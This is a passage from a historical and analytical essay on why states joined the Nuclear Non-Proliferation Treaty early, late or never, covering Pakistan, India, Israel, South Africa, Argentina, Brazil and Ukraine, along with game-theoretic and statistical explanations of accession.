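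### Afghanistan comes first

The Carter administration tried both inducements and punishment to stop Pakistan from buying a French reprocessing plant. The National Security Archive (2010) reports that in April 1977 the State Department proposed offering Bhutto fighter aircraft, economic aid and a secure fuel supply if he gave up the purchase. Carter was sceptical, and the army overthrew Bhutto that July. The United States quietly suspended development aid in September, and France abandoned the sale in 1978.

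By then Pakistan had another route to a bomb. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had stolen centrifuge designs from the enrichment company Urenco in the Netherlands. When American officials discovered that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant, they cut off aid again, in April 1979. They also asked India and Pakistan to agree on mutual restraint. India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, replied that if Pakistan prepared to test a bomb he would act at once "to smash it". European governments were unenthusiastic about joining the American pressure.

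Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States needed Pakistan's help against them. In January 1980 Harold Brown, the defense secretary, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being", according to Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option*. President Ronald Reagan's administration then agreed to a six-year, $3.2 billion aid package. It hoped that a closer security relationship would eventually persuade Pakistan that it did not need a bomb.

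American officials kept complaining about Pakistan's nuclear programme. In July 1982 Reagan sent General Vernon Walters to confront Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, with evidence of secret nuclear purchases, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Reagan later asked Zia to keep uranium enrichment below 5 per cent, but did not directly threaten to cut aid if he refused, according to NDTV's *To maintain ties during Afghan war, US ignored Pakistan's nuclear smuggling*. In 1987 American authorities arrested a Pakistani, Arshed Pervez, on nuclear smuggling charges. The head of the US arms control agency, Kenneth Adelman, wanted to reduce aid in response, the National Security Archive (2013) reports. Washington continued the aid until 1990, soon after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, and then cut it off on the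 ground that Pakistan was developing nuclear weapons, according to Dawn's *US found Zia ul Haq most patriotic liar on nukes*.

Scholars disagree about how far the United States gave up on non-proliferation in these years. According to Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, American opposition to the Pakistani programme never fully receded and shifted towards preventing a test. The historian Hal Brands suspects that they overstate that opposition, and cites Brown's remark, in a collection of reviews (Maddux and Macdonald, *Article Review Forum 68*, 2017). Both views fit the record, because Washington kept making demands about enrichment, smuggling and testing but did not enforce them while it needed Pakistan. Asking Pakistan to join the treaty was no longer realistic.

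### Too late to join with a bomb

*A Pakistani Perspective on Nuclear Disarmament and Non-proliferation* (Nayyar, 2008) points out that the treaty's 1967 cut-off lets India, Pakistan and Israel join only as non-nuclear-weapon states. The longer India and Pakistan stayed out, the more they would have to give up to join. In 1968 they could have joined by giving up the option of building nuclear weapons. Once they had weapons, they would have had to destroy them and let inspectors account for the nuclear material.

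The rule made sense for the treaty's sponsors. If any country that built a bomb could join as a nuclear power, the treaty would reward the behaviour it was meant to prevent, and members that had given up their programmes would feel cheated. But the rule left no middle status for a country that was willing to accept some limits but not to disarm. To join, India would have to disarm while China kept its weapons, and Pakistan would have to trust India to disarm at the same time.

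### The 1998 sanctions

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. American law required sanctions against any country that tested a bomb, other than the five recognised nuclear powers. President Bill Clinton ended most aid, arms sales and government credit to both countries, and the United States opposed loans to them from international banks. Japan, a major donor to both, suspended new aid. In June the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1172, which urged them to join the treaty without delay and without conditions.

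Neither India nor Pakistan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American negotiators concentrated on more modest goals, especially getting both countries to sign the new treaty banning nuclear tests. Pakistan offered to join the test ban together with India, according to The Express Tribune, but neither has signed.

The sanctions hurt Pakistan more than India because Pakistan depended more on international loans. The United States soon began to relax them. In July 1998 Congress exempted credit for farm exports, partly so that American farmers could keep selling wheat to Pakistan. Clinton waived other measures later that year. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining test-related sanctions on 22 September 2001, shortly after the 9/11 attacks, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

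### The exemption for India

In July 2005 Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a plan to reopen nuclear trade. India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, put the civilian plants under IAEA inspection and continue its voluntary halt to testing. The United States would change its own export law and ask other suppliers to relax theirs. The IAEA's board approved India's inspection agreement in August 2008. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its full-scope safeguards rule on 6 September, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out for tighter conditions.

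Critics argued that India had obtained the main commercial benefit of membership without giving up its weapons. India had met neither of the conditions for new buyers that the treaty's members endorsed in 1995. Critics also pointed out that India was short of uranium, so every tonne it imported for power stations could free a tonne of its own for weapons.

Supporters replied that India was not going to join anyway, and that more than thirty years of exclusion had not stopped it from building an arsenal. Under the plan, inspections would cover 14 of the 22 reactors that India was running or building, up from six. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, supported the agreement because he thought it would bring India closer to the non-proliferation system.

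The additional inspections were a gain because they kept imported fuel, and the plutonium made from it, out of weapons. They did little to limit India's arsenal, since India chose which reactors to declare civilian and kept eight off the list. The exemption rewarded a country that had stayed out of the treaty, although by 2008 almost no others remained outside. A member thinking of leaving could still conclude that suppliers might eventually relent for an important enough country.

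Pakistan wanted the same treatment and did not get it. At the UN in April 2011, its representative called the exemption an example of "double standards", according to NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Chronology*. China continued to supply Pakistan with reactors, claiming that an older agreement covered the sales. Australia agreed in 2014 to sell uranium to India, which its 1977 rule had excluded. The United States gained less commercially than it had hoped. By 2025 no American company had built a reactor in India under the agreement, partly because an Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

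### Where the three stand

All three countries were still outside the treaty in 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that India had about 180 nuclear warheads, Pakistan 170 and Israel 90.

India says it will not join as a non-nuclear-weapon state and supports disarmament only if it applies to every country. Pakistan also refuses to give up its weapons to join, and now asks for equal treatment with India in nuclear trade more than for both countries to join the treaty together. Both applied in 2016 to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which admits members by consensus. China has opposed admitting India without an agreed rule for countries outside the treaty.

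Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, a policy close to what Rabin's 1968 definition of "introducing" them allowed. Israel says regional peace must come before a nuclear-free zone in the Middle East.

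## What brought in the holdouts of the 1990s?

In 1990 many states besides India, Pakistan and Israel were outside the treaty, but by the end of the decade almost none were. South Africa, Argentina, Brazil, France and China all joined, and so did the new countries formed from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Membership rose from about 140 states in mid-1991 to 187 when Brazil acceded in September 1998.

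France and China, which acceded in 1992, had the easiest decision because they could keep their arsenals by joining as nuclear-weapon states. The other holdouts had to give something up. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil did so after their main reasons for wanting a bomb had gone. Ukraine still feared Russia but gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in exchange for fuel, money and written assurances.

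### South Africa under sanctions

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. In 1971, its officials began studying nuclear explosives for civil engineering. Portugal then gave up its colonies in Angola and Mozambique, and Soviet-backed Cuban troops began arriving in Angola in 1975. South Africa's white-minority government, increasingly isolated because of apartheid, decided that it needed a deterrent.

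Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that later dismantled the weapons, describes the strategy the government adopted in April 1978. At first, the government would neither confirm nor deny having a bomb. If an enemy threatened South African territory, it would privately tell the United States or another power, hoping to provoke an intervention. If that failed, it would announce the weapons or test one. The government never went beyond the first step. It completed six bombs, and Stumpf puts the total cost at about $200 million.

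The United States tried to use nuclear fuel as leverage. In 1976 it stopped supplying South Africa's research reactor, although the IAEA inspected the reactor and South Africa had already paid for the next delivery. After passing an export law in 1978, the United States also refused to release uranium it had enriched for South Africa's Koeberg power station, but still charged for the work. South Africa responded by enriching its own fuel for both the reactor and the power station.

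Stumpf thinks this lost the United States the little influence it had and pushed South Africa further towards the bomb. Van Wyk and Van Wyk likewise call sanctions a catalyst in *From the nuclear laager to the non-proliferation club*. But by Stumpf's own dates, the government had approved work on nuclear explosives in 1974, two years before the first fuel cut-off, so the cut-off may have hardened its attitude but did not start the programme.

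South Africa also lost its seat on the IAEA's board in 1977, and in 1979 the agency's members barred it from their annual conference. According to Stumpf, the government concluded that joining the treaty would be worthless without political reform at home. Other countries were punishing South Africa for apartheid as well as for its nuclear programme, so they could offer little relief in return for a signature alone.

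### War, then apartheid, then the treaty

President P. W. Botha of South Africa had many of the inducements to join the treaty that his successor would have, but he did not join. By 1987 South African forces had reached a stalemate against Cuban and Angolan troops. South Africa was also threatened with expulsion from the IAEA. In July 1988 it asked the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union for talks about the treaty. Botha saw political and economic benefits in joining but feared a backlash in municipal elections, according to a 1988 assessment summarised in NonProArchive's *South Africa* (2023). The assessment predicted that South Africa was unlikely to give up its weapons capability even if it joined.

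South Africa's foreign ministry was already arguing against the bomb. *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (van Wyk and Möser, 2019) describes a September 1988 memorandum in which the ministry asked against whom South Africa could use such a weapon. The ministry argued that uncertainty about the bomb had not stopped sanctions or attacks by the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and that confirming the bomb existed might provoke the superpowers into striking first.

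That December South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement that gave Namibia independence and sent 50,000 Cuban soldiers home from Angola. Botha had a stroke in January 1989, and F. W. de Klerk took office as his successor in September. De Klerk soon ordered a review of the weapons programme, and he ended the programme in November. Technicians began taking the bombs apart in July 1990 and had largely finished by the end of June 1991. South Africa acceded to the treaty on 10 July.

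De Klerk kept all this secret until March 1993. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), he told parliament that the end of the war and of the Cold War had made the deterrent "superfluous" and an obstacle to better foreign relations. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* reports that he denied having wanted to keep the bomb from a future black-led government. Stumpf never heard him raise that concern, but Niel Barnard, the head of the intelligence service, later called it an important reason for giving up the bomb. De Klerk could hardly have admitted such a motive while negotiating with the ANC, so his denial does not settle the question.

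South Africa's isolation better explains why it joined the treaty than the end of the war does. The end of the war meant it could do without the bombs, but it could have scrapped them and stayed outside the treaty. Within months of acceding, South Africa returned to the IAEA's annual conference after a 12-year absence, and by 1993 the United States had lifted its nuclear sanctions. These rewards attracted de Klerk because he was also dismantling apartheid and could expect other countries to accept South Africa again.

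### The neighbours' part

In March 1990 de Klerk's government also tried linkage, telling the treaty's three sponsors that South Africa would sign if Zambia, Mozambique, Angola, Zimbabwe and Namibia did the same. A top-secret paper by the South African Department of Foreign Affairs, *South Africa's Position Regarding Entry into the KSV* (1991), records that the five states wanted South Africa in the treaty but would not join together with it and expected it to sign first.

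The condition was partly for voters at home. The historian Robin Möser argues in *SA the only country to have dismantled its nuclear weapons capability* (Mail & Guardian, 2021) that de Klerk feared a coup by the white right and did not want to appear to give in to foreign pressure. If the major powers persuaded the neighbours to join, de Klerk could present accession as a regional agreement that South Africa had brought about.

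Mozambique joined in September 1990, and Zambia and Tanzania in the spring of 1991. South Africa then acceded without waiting for its other neighbours. Making its accession conditional on theirs worked better than Egypt's similar condition on Israel, because South Africa's neighbours had no weapons programme to give up. De Klerk had also already decided to disarm, so he could drop the condition once it had served its purpose.

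### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil both had enrichment plants that the IAEA could not inspect, and both rejected the treaty as discriminatory. Neither was preparing for war with the other. Carasales, an Argentine ambassador, writes in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* (1995) that their nuclear rivalry came more from the need to keep up with a competitor than from fear for their security.

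Argentina and Brazil settled their main quarrel, over the waters of the Paraná River, in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the next year. Both had military-led governments at the time, so democracy cannot explain how the rapprochement began. Dunlap's *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* shows that nuclear officials had been working towards technical cooperation even earlier. But progress was slow until civilian presidents took over, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina in 1983 and José Sarney in Brazil in 1985.

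Alfonsín and Sarney made nuclear cooperation part of a wider programme of economic integration. They showed each other their secret enrichment plants, and each government told the other about its success in enriching uranium before announcing it publicly. Until 1989 none of their joint documents mentioned inspection. The visits built trust between the two governments, but other countries still suspected both of wanting a bomb.

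Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, therefore added formal commitments in stages:

1. In November 1990 they agreed to set up a common system of nuclear accounts and a joint inspection agency, known as ABACC, in which inspectors from each country check the other's plants.
2. In July 1991 they signed a treaty that limited both countries to peaceful uses of nuclear energy. It also banned "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which both had insisted on since the 1960s.
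3. In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that put all nuclear material in both countries under international safeguards.
4. In 1994 both brought into force the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in Latin America. They had first won amendments that gave special inspections to the IAEA and better protected commercial secrets.

Argentina acceded to the NPT in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998. By then, joining required almost nothing new of them. Carasales notes that their 1991 safeguards agreement already contained obligations virtually identical to the NPT's, although both governments still strongly opposed the treaty when they signed it. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra, 2018) describes the two countries' bilateral commitment as a replacement for NPT membership. The bilateral commitment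 let them accept the substance of the treaty as equals, without first accepting its division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

Foreign pressure contributed, because Argentina and Brazil brought in the IAEA only after they realised that their own arrangements did not satisfy other governments. Trade rules explain the last step less well, because both countries had agreed to full-scope safeguards before the main suppliers began requiring them in 1992.

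The reasons for Brazil's final decision are harder to establish. Reis da Silva and Mallmann (2019) find that the Treaty of Tlatelolco did not stop the United States from pressing Argentina and Brazil to join the NPT. But American pressure had failed for decades while Brazil still wanted to protect its option of building nuclear weapons. From early 1997, the only other UN members outside the NPT were India, Pakistan, Israel and Cuba, so staying out made Brazil conspicuous and gained it very little.

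### Ukraine's inherited warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left long-range nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus as well as Russia. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined. In May 1992 the three countries signed the Lisbon Protocol with Russia and the United States. The three took on the Soviet Union's duties under an arms reduction treaty and promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states, as OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* explains.

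Belarus, which had the fewest weapons and close ties to Moscow, joined the treaty in 1993. Kazakhstan followed in February 1994, when its president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, visited Washington and President Clinton announced that American aid to the country would more than triple.

Ukraine took longer. It had let Russia remove its shorter-range nuclear weapons by May 1992 without compensation for the uranium in them. Russian politicians were also claiming Crimea, and in July 1993 Russia's parliament declared the Crimean port of Sevastopol a Russian city. In November 1993 the Ukrainian parliament approved the arms reduction treaty but rejected the duty to join the NPT, and said Ukraine would eliminate only part of the arsenal.

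The Clinton administration at first continued its predecessor's tough line, but in the spring of 1993 it offered Ukraine a broader partnership and joined Ukraine's talks with Russia, according to Euromaidan Press (2014). On 14 January 1994 the presidents of the three countries signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine agreed to send all its warheads to Russia for dismantling, at least 200 of them within ten months. In the same period, Russia would supply Ukraine's power stations with fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States would advance Russia $60 million to help pay for this, and give Ukraine at least $175 million to help dismantle its missiles.

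Warheads and fuel would move at the same time, so neither Ukraine nor Russia had to deliver everything first and hope the other followed. Ukraine's parliament dropped its objections in stages. On 16 November 1994 it approved accession to the NPT, on condition that the nuclear powers gave Ukraine security guarantees in a legal document.

### The wording of the Budapest Memorandum

The United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine on 5 December 1994, and Ukraine joined the NPT the same day. Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar memoranda. Ukraine's memorandum has six short paragraphs, and nearly all of them repeat older promises.

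| What the three powers promised | Where the promise already existed |
|---|---|
| To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 East-West declaration |
| Not to threaten or use force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows | UN Charter |
| Not to use economic coercion to override Ukraine's sovereign rights | Helsinki Final Act |
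| To seek immediate Security Council action if anyone attacks or threatens Ukraine with nuclear weapons | The 1968 declarations made with Resolution 255 |
| Not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it joins a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies | American and British declarations of 1978 |
| To consult if questions arise about these commitments | New |

None of the paragraphs commits anyone to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because they used "guarantees" for promises of military help, such as those to NATO allies. The Ukrainian and Russian texts, which are equally authentic, use the word for guarantees. Ukraine's parliament could therefore say its condition had been met, although Ukraine had not received the kind of guarantee it asked for.

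The memorandum took effect on signature, without a vote in the US Senate. Ukraine did not register it with the United Nations until 2 October 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea (National Security Archive, *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession to the Treaty*, 1994).

### 2014 and 2022

Russia broke the first two promises in 2014, when it took Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. It broke them again in February 2022, when it invaded the whole country. In March 2014 Ukraine asked for the consultations the memorandum provides for. American and British ministers met Ukraine's foreign minister in Paris, but Russia's did not attend. Russia vetoed Security Council resolutions on its actions in both years. The promise to seek the Council's help did not apply anyway, because Russia had attacked with conventional weapons.

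Russia plainly promised more in the memorandum's first three paragraphs than not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, although Russian officials have argued that it promised only that. The United States and Britain did not break the memorandum by declining to fight. It also did not require them to send Ukraine the large amounts of weapons they have sent, so a government offered similar assurances could not count on the same help.

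On the thirtieth anniversary of the Budapest Memorandum, Ukraine's foreign ministry called it a monument to short-sightedness and said that only NATO membership would be a real guarantee. Written assurances had always been weak, but before Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014, a government could hope that a nuclear power would not attack a country it had persuaded to disarm. No member has left the NPT because of Ukraine's experience, but that experience makes such assurances much harder to offer to a state that fears one of the countries giving them.

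### Could Ukraine have kept them?

In 1993 the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent, because it could not defend itself against Russia with conventional forces and no Western country would guarantee its security. Steven Miller, another American scholar, replied that if Ukraine tried to keep the weapons, it would lose Western support and could provoke a Russian attack before it had a usable arsenal.

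Ukraine had the warheads on its territory, but Moscow controlled the codes needed to launch them. Van Wyk and Möser mention in passing that the former Soviet republics lacked the money and other means to control and maintain the weapons. Mariana Budjeryn, who has studied the Ukrainian archives, thinks this underestimates Ukraine, which had missile factories and skilled engineers and could probably have gained control of some weapons in time. But it had no plants for making or servicing warheads, and building such plants would have been slow and expensive.

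Ukraine could probably have held out longer and perhaps got better terms, but in 1994 its economy was collapsing, it owed Russia large sums for oil and gas, and it needed the reactor fuel. We can't know whether a small arsenal would have deterred Russia in 2014 or 2022, because keeping one would also have changed what happened in between, including Ukraine's relations with the West.

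## What explains who joined early, late or never?

Most states joined the treaty without asking for much. Japan held out for equal inspections, Ukraine wanted fuel and written assurances, and India never received an offer it would accept. Verdier treats these as differences in how much it would take to get each state to join. In his 2008 model, whose basic inequality appeared earlier, a state joins in response to some mix of rewards and threats, and the treaty's sponsors decide which states are worth the effort.

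### What it takes to get a state to join

The model starts with two rival states, each deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. A state that arms alone gains influence over its rival, worth z, and pays c for the weapons. If only the rival arms, the state loses z. If both arm, each pays c and neither gains influence.

| Payoff to the state | Rival does not arm | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State does not arm | 0 | −z |
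| State arms | z − c | −c |

If z is larger than c, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by arming, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if neither armed.

Arming improves the state's payoff by z − c in either column. The sponsors have to cancel that gain with the reward a and the penalty for staying out, written here as D. This gives the earlier inequality, rearranged:

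a ≥ z − c − D

Verdier's compliance cost, z, is high for a state with a dangerous rival. The cost of weapons, c, matters relative to a state's means, so large and rich states are harder to win over.

Because the gain from arming is the same in both columns, what it would take to get a state to join does not depend on whether its rival joins. This is hard to reconcile with Pakistan's offer to sign if India did, or with Egypt's condition about Israel. Verdier accepts elsewhere that states prefer to join with their neighbours, and finds weak statistical evidence that they did, but the inequality leaves this out.

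### Why some states got a separate deal

A simplified example shows how the sponsors would choose. Suppose weapons cost 2 and the penalty for staying out is 1.

| Compliance cost (z) | Reward needed (z − 2 − 1) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 |

Now suppose that eight states have a compliance cost of 5 and one has a cost of 7. The sponsors could bring in all nine by writing a reward of 4 into the treaty, at a total cost of 36, but eight of the states would get twice what they needed. The sponsors could instead offer every state 2, for a total of 18, and negotiate a top-up of 2 with the ninth. This would cost 20 plus the cost of the negotiation, so it is cheaper if the negotiation costs less than 16.

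A treaty saves the sponsors from bargaining with every state separately, but its common offer gives some states more than they needed to join. If negotiating took no time or effort, the sponsors could instead offer each state just enough. Verdier concludes that they should rely on the treaty alone for states that would give up little by complying, and add bilateral deals for states that would give up a moderate amount.

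A state with a compliance cost of 9 would need the standard 2 and a top-up of 4. The sponsors leave it out if its membership is worth less to them than that total of 6 plus the cost of negotiating. (In the full model they would pay slightly more, because a state that joins is one they no longer have to punish.)

Verdier argues that a promise to defend every non-nuclear state would have been wasted on many that would have joined without it, which helps explain why the treaty contains no such guarantee. This argument fits the American objection in 1966 that a guarantee would cover too many countries.

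### Why tougher pressure needs tougher enforcement

A state can also join and then cheat. Let q be the chance that nobody catches it, and s the penalty if someone does. Cheating gains the state z − c. If caught, it loses its reward as well as suffering the penalty, so it stays honest if

(1 − q)(a + s) ≥ z − c

Suppose the sponsors pay the smallest reward that gets the state to join, a = z − c − D. The penalty for cheating then has to be at least

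s = q(z − c)/(1 − q) + D

The penalty for cheating must rise with D because pressure on outsiders lets the sponsors offer members smaller rewards, and a member with a small reward has less to lose if caught. In the example, suppose that cheats escape detection half the time. For a state with a compliance cost of 5, the penalty must be 4 when D is 1. If the sponsors raise D to 3, the state will join without a reward, but the penalty must rise to 6.

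If the sponsors instead kept the reward at 2, the higher D would bring in states with a compliance cost of 7. These states have more to gain by cheating, and deterring them takes a penalty of 8. Verdier emphasises that pressure brings in members that are harder to deter from cheating.

The treaty's mechanisms provide only part of this. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the treaty and the IAEA work by detecting violations, because neither has the power to enforce the rules. Inspectors can therefore reduce q, but governments have to supply s.

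The model does not settle what balance of rewards and threats the sponsors should use. It gives a different solution for every level of D. A mix of rewards and both kinds of threat is best only if a unit of reward costs the sponsors exactly as much as a unit of one threat plus a unit of the other. Verdier acknowledges how narrow this condition is and takes it to reflect the unresolved argument over rewards and threats.

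### The test on ratification dates

Verdier tested the model on the dates when states ratified or acceded, up to 2002, leaving out the five recognised nuclear powers. The test uses Cox regression, a statistical method for analysing the time until an event, to compare how quickly different kinds of states joined. Depending on the version of the test, the data cover 142 countries, of which 136 joined, or 157 countries, of which 151 joined.

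To estimate how much a state would lose by complying, Verdier looked partly at its past conflict with states that shared a border or lay within 400 miles across water. Verdier also looked at whether the state was in an "enduring rivalry", meaning at least six militarised disputes with the same country over twenty years. To measure rewards, Verdier recorded whether the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) had a formal duty to defend the state, and how much American aid it received per person. Wealth and population were used as proxies for the ability to afford a bomb.

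| Characteristic or period | Rate of joining, other things equal |
|---|---|
| In an enduring rivalry | 41 per cent lower |
| Superpower defence guarantee | 71 per cent higher |
| Member of the Rio Pact | 57 per cent lower |
| Wealth per person, one standard deviation above average | 35 per cent lower |
| Population, one standard deviation above average | 23 per cent lower |
| American aid per person, one standard deviation above average | 4 per cent higher |
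| 1991–2002 | 131 per cent higher |
| 1977–91 (separate version of the test) | 50 per cent lower |

In the first version of Verdier's test, neither past hostility nor a defence guarantee had a statistically significant effect. Verdier traced this result to members of the Rio Pact, the 1947 defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries. Both effects appeared once membership was added as a separate factor. Rio Pact members also had an American guarantee, so the estimates for the guarantee and for membership together imply that they joined about a quarter more slowly than similar states with no guarantee.

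Verdier has no ready explanation beyond Latin America's "love-hate relation" with the United States. Another possible explanation is that Argentina and Brazil's nuclear rivalry was mostly about keeping up with each other, which an American promise of defence would do little to settle. But this can't account for the whole region, and an explanation made after looking at the results is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

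The result for rivalry fits the case histories well. India, Pakistan and Israel all had hostile neighbours, and South Africa joined after the war on its borders had ended. But the 41 per cent is only an average. The effect of rivalry failed a test of whether it stayed constant over time, although the model as a whole passed.

The result for guarantees is harder to interpret because the superpowers protected states that were already close to them, and those states might have followed their lead anyway. Most of the important guarantees were also older than the treaty. The United States had promised to defend West Germany and Japan long before it asked them to sign, so it was hardly offering protection in exchange for their signatures. The guarantees probably reduced their need for a bomb, which in the model means a lower z.

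The small effect of American aid depends on how Verdier set up the test. Aid appeared to slow joining until Verdier dropped a measure of democracy, which also raised the number of countries in the test from 142 to 157.

Verdier attributes the slump of 1977–91 to the breakdown of cooperation among nuclear exporters and to weak inspections, which made it easier to stay out of the treaty and to cheat on it. The timing fits, but the United States, Canada and Australia were tightening their own export rules in those years. The comparison period also includes the 1990s, when the end of the Cold War changed much more than nuclear trade.

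Verdier's explanation of the slump is also hard to reconcile with the solved model. In that model, when punishing outsiders becomes more burdensome, the sponsors do best by bringing in more states, so that they have fewer to punish. Verdier's explanation requires them to have let the pressure weaken and offered nothing in its place. They may have done that, but then they failed to do what was best for them under the model.

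In the model, the sponsors also punish the states they leave out. But Israel got Phantom jets, India kept receiving reactor fuel and Pakistan got $3.2 billion in aid. Verdier counts the concessions to India and Pakistan as part of the breakdown after 1977, but the sale to Israel came long before it.

### States that needed little persuading

A common explanation of the treaty's success is that most members liked its "grand bargain", which offered them civilian technology and a promise of disarmament in return for not acquiring the bomb. Verdier lists Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco among the countries that ratified quickly. They were at peace with their neighbours, and joining gave them access to American fuel for research reactors.

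Swango found that the negotiators shared no such understanding, which weakens the part of the bargain about technology. A more convincing part is that each state gave up the bomb on the understanding that others would too. Gibbons considers the most important benefit of membership to be knowing that neighbours and possible enemies will not get nuclear weapons.

In 1963, according to Verdier, Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans that his country could develop nuclear weapons fairly quickly but did not want to. Its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Erlander hoped that an agreement among the great powers would spare his government the choice.

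The best way to get a country in Sweden's position to sign was to get another country to sign. This does not explain the behavior of a government that wanted everyone else to give up the bomb while keeping the option to build one itself, as some Australian officials did in 1968.

### Did the superpowers collude?

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the grand bargain with coercion. They argue that most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will comply if others do. A few states want the bomb anyway, and if they got it, the rest might reconsider complying. The superpowers therefore have to coerce these states, which is feasible only because there are few of them.

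The superpowers also have to restrain their allies together, because either one would lose if it held its friends back while the other armed its own. In a review of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019), Coe argues that if Washington let selected allies have the bomb, Moscow would do the same, and both would lose influence over the new nuclear states without gaining much advantage over each other. President Kennedy had a similar fear that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with nuclear weapons.

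Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from the treaty negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Gibbons gives an example from the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union detected preparations for a South African nuclear test and alerted the United States, which pressed South Africa to stop. The cooperation prevented the test but did not end South Africa's weapons programme.

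Historians are less convinced that trouble with France and China, allies that had recently acquired nuclear weapons, turned the superpowers against the spread of the bomb. In Maddux and Macdonald, Leopoldo Nuti disputes this claim and thinks the main cause was the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States. In his account, once both superpowers were vulnerable, they needed to stabilise Europe, which meant keeping nuclear weapons away from West Germany.

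If Nuti is right, the superpowers should have cared much more about some holdouts than others, and the Soviet record suggests that Moscow did. Nuti cites research by Balazs Szalontai in which a Soviet diplomat says that the treaty is directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, which took place after West Germany had signed the treaty.

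Nuti also objects that Coe and Vaynman divide the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states and ignore the grey area between them. Several of the most important cases fall in that area, including Israel, which has undeclared nuclear weapons, and Japan, which is able to build them. Another reviewer, Elisabeth Roehrlich, asks how earlier cooperation fits the theory, since the superpowers helped create the IAEA in the 1950s and agreed on a partial test ban in 1963.

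The American record also counts against the collusion theory. In 1972 Nixon advised Japan to take its time over ratifying, which a government colluding to enforce the treaty would not have done. Still, collusion explains why Moscow wanted America's allies in the treaty and was willing to restrain its own allies, which American policy alone cannot explain.

The theory also implies that enforcement will weaken if the great powers stop cooperating. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) reports that Russia and China once supported sanctions on Iran and North Korea but now obstruct them.

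### How much was American persuasion?

Gibbons gives the United States most of the credit for bringing reluctant states into the treaty. Shaw (2022), in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, a review of Gibbons's book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, describes methods that range in the effort they require. A message from an embassy takes the least. Requests from one national leader to another take more, and threats and inducements such as nuclear assistance take more still.

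Gibbons argues that the method the United States needs to bring a state into the treaty depends on how "embedded" that state is in the American-led order, meaning how closely its preferences and values match American ones. Diplomacy should be enough for a close partner, but the United States may need to coerce a hostile state. Gibbons tests this on Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba, and concludes that American influence explains their decisions to join better than security, fairness or economic interests do.

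Cuba is the most surprising of the four. In the late 1960s the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that Cuba's participation did not concern the Soviet Union, which does not fit well with the idea that each superpower brought its own client states into the treaty. Cuba joined only in 2002. That year John Bolton, a State Department official, claimed without proof that Cuba had a biological weapons programme, while the United States was threatening Iraq over such weapons. Shaw's account suggests that fear of an attack pushed Cuba into the treaty. If security concerns explained states' choices, a threatened state should want a bomb more, as North Korea did. But Cuba had little prospect of building one, so it gave up almost nothing by joining.

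Sukin's review *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2023) points out that Israel was highly embedded and never joined. It also cites South Korea, a close ally that Sukin thinks joined because Washington threatened to withdraw military support. South Korea is a weaker counterexample, since O'Mahoney's evidence points to Canada's ultimatum over a reactor sale. But that explanation is also a problem for Gibbons, because it means the decisive pressure did not come from the United States.

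Japan and Egypt fit Gibbons's account better, although in these cases American influence is hard to separate from economic interest. Egypt wanted reactors that the United States was offering to sell. In Japan, mixed signals from Washington gave opponents of ratification an argument, so the government was clearly paying attention to American policy. West Germany was too, but it signed after an election, not after a change in that policy.

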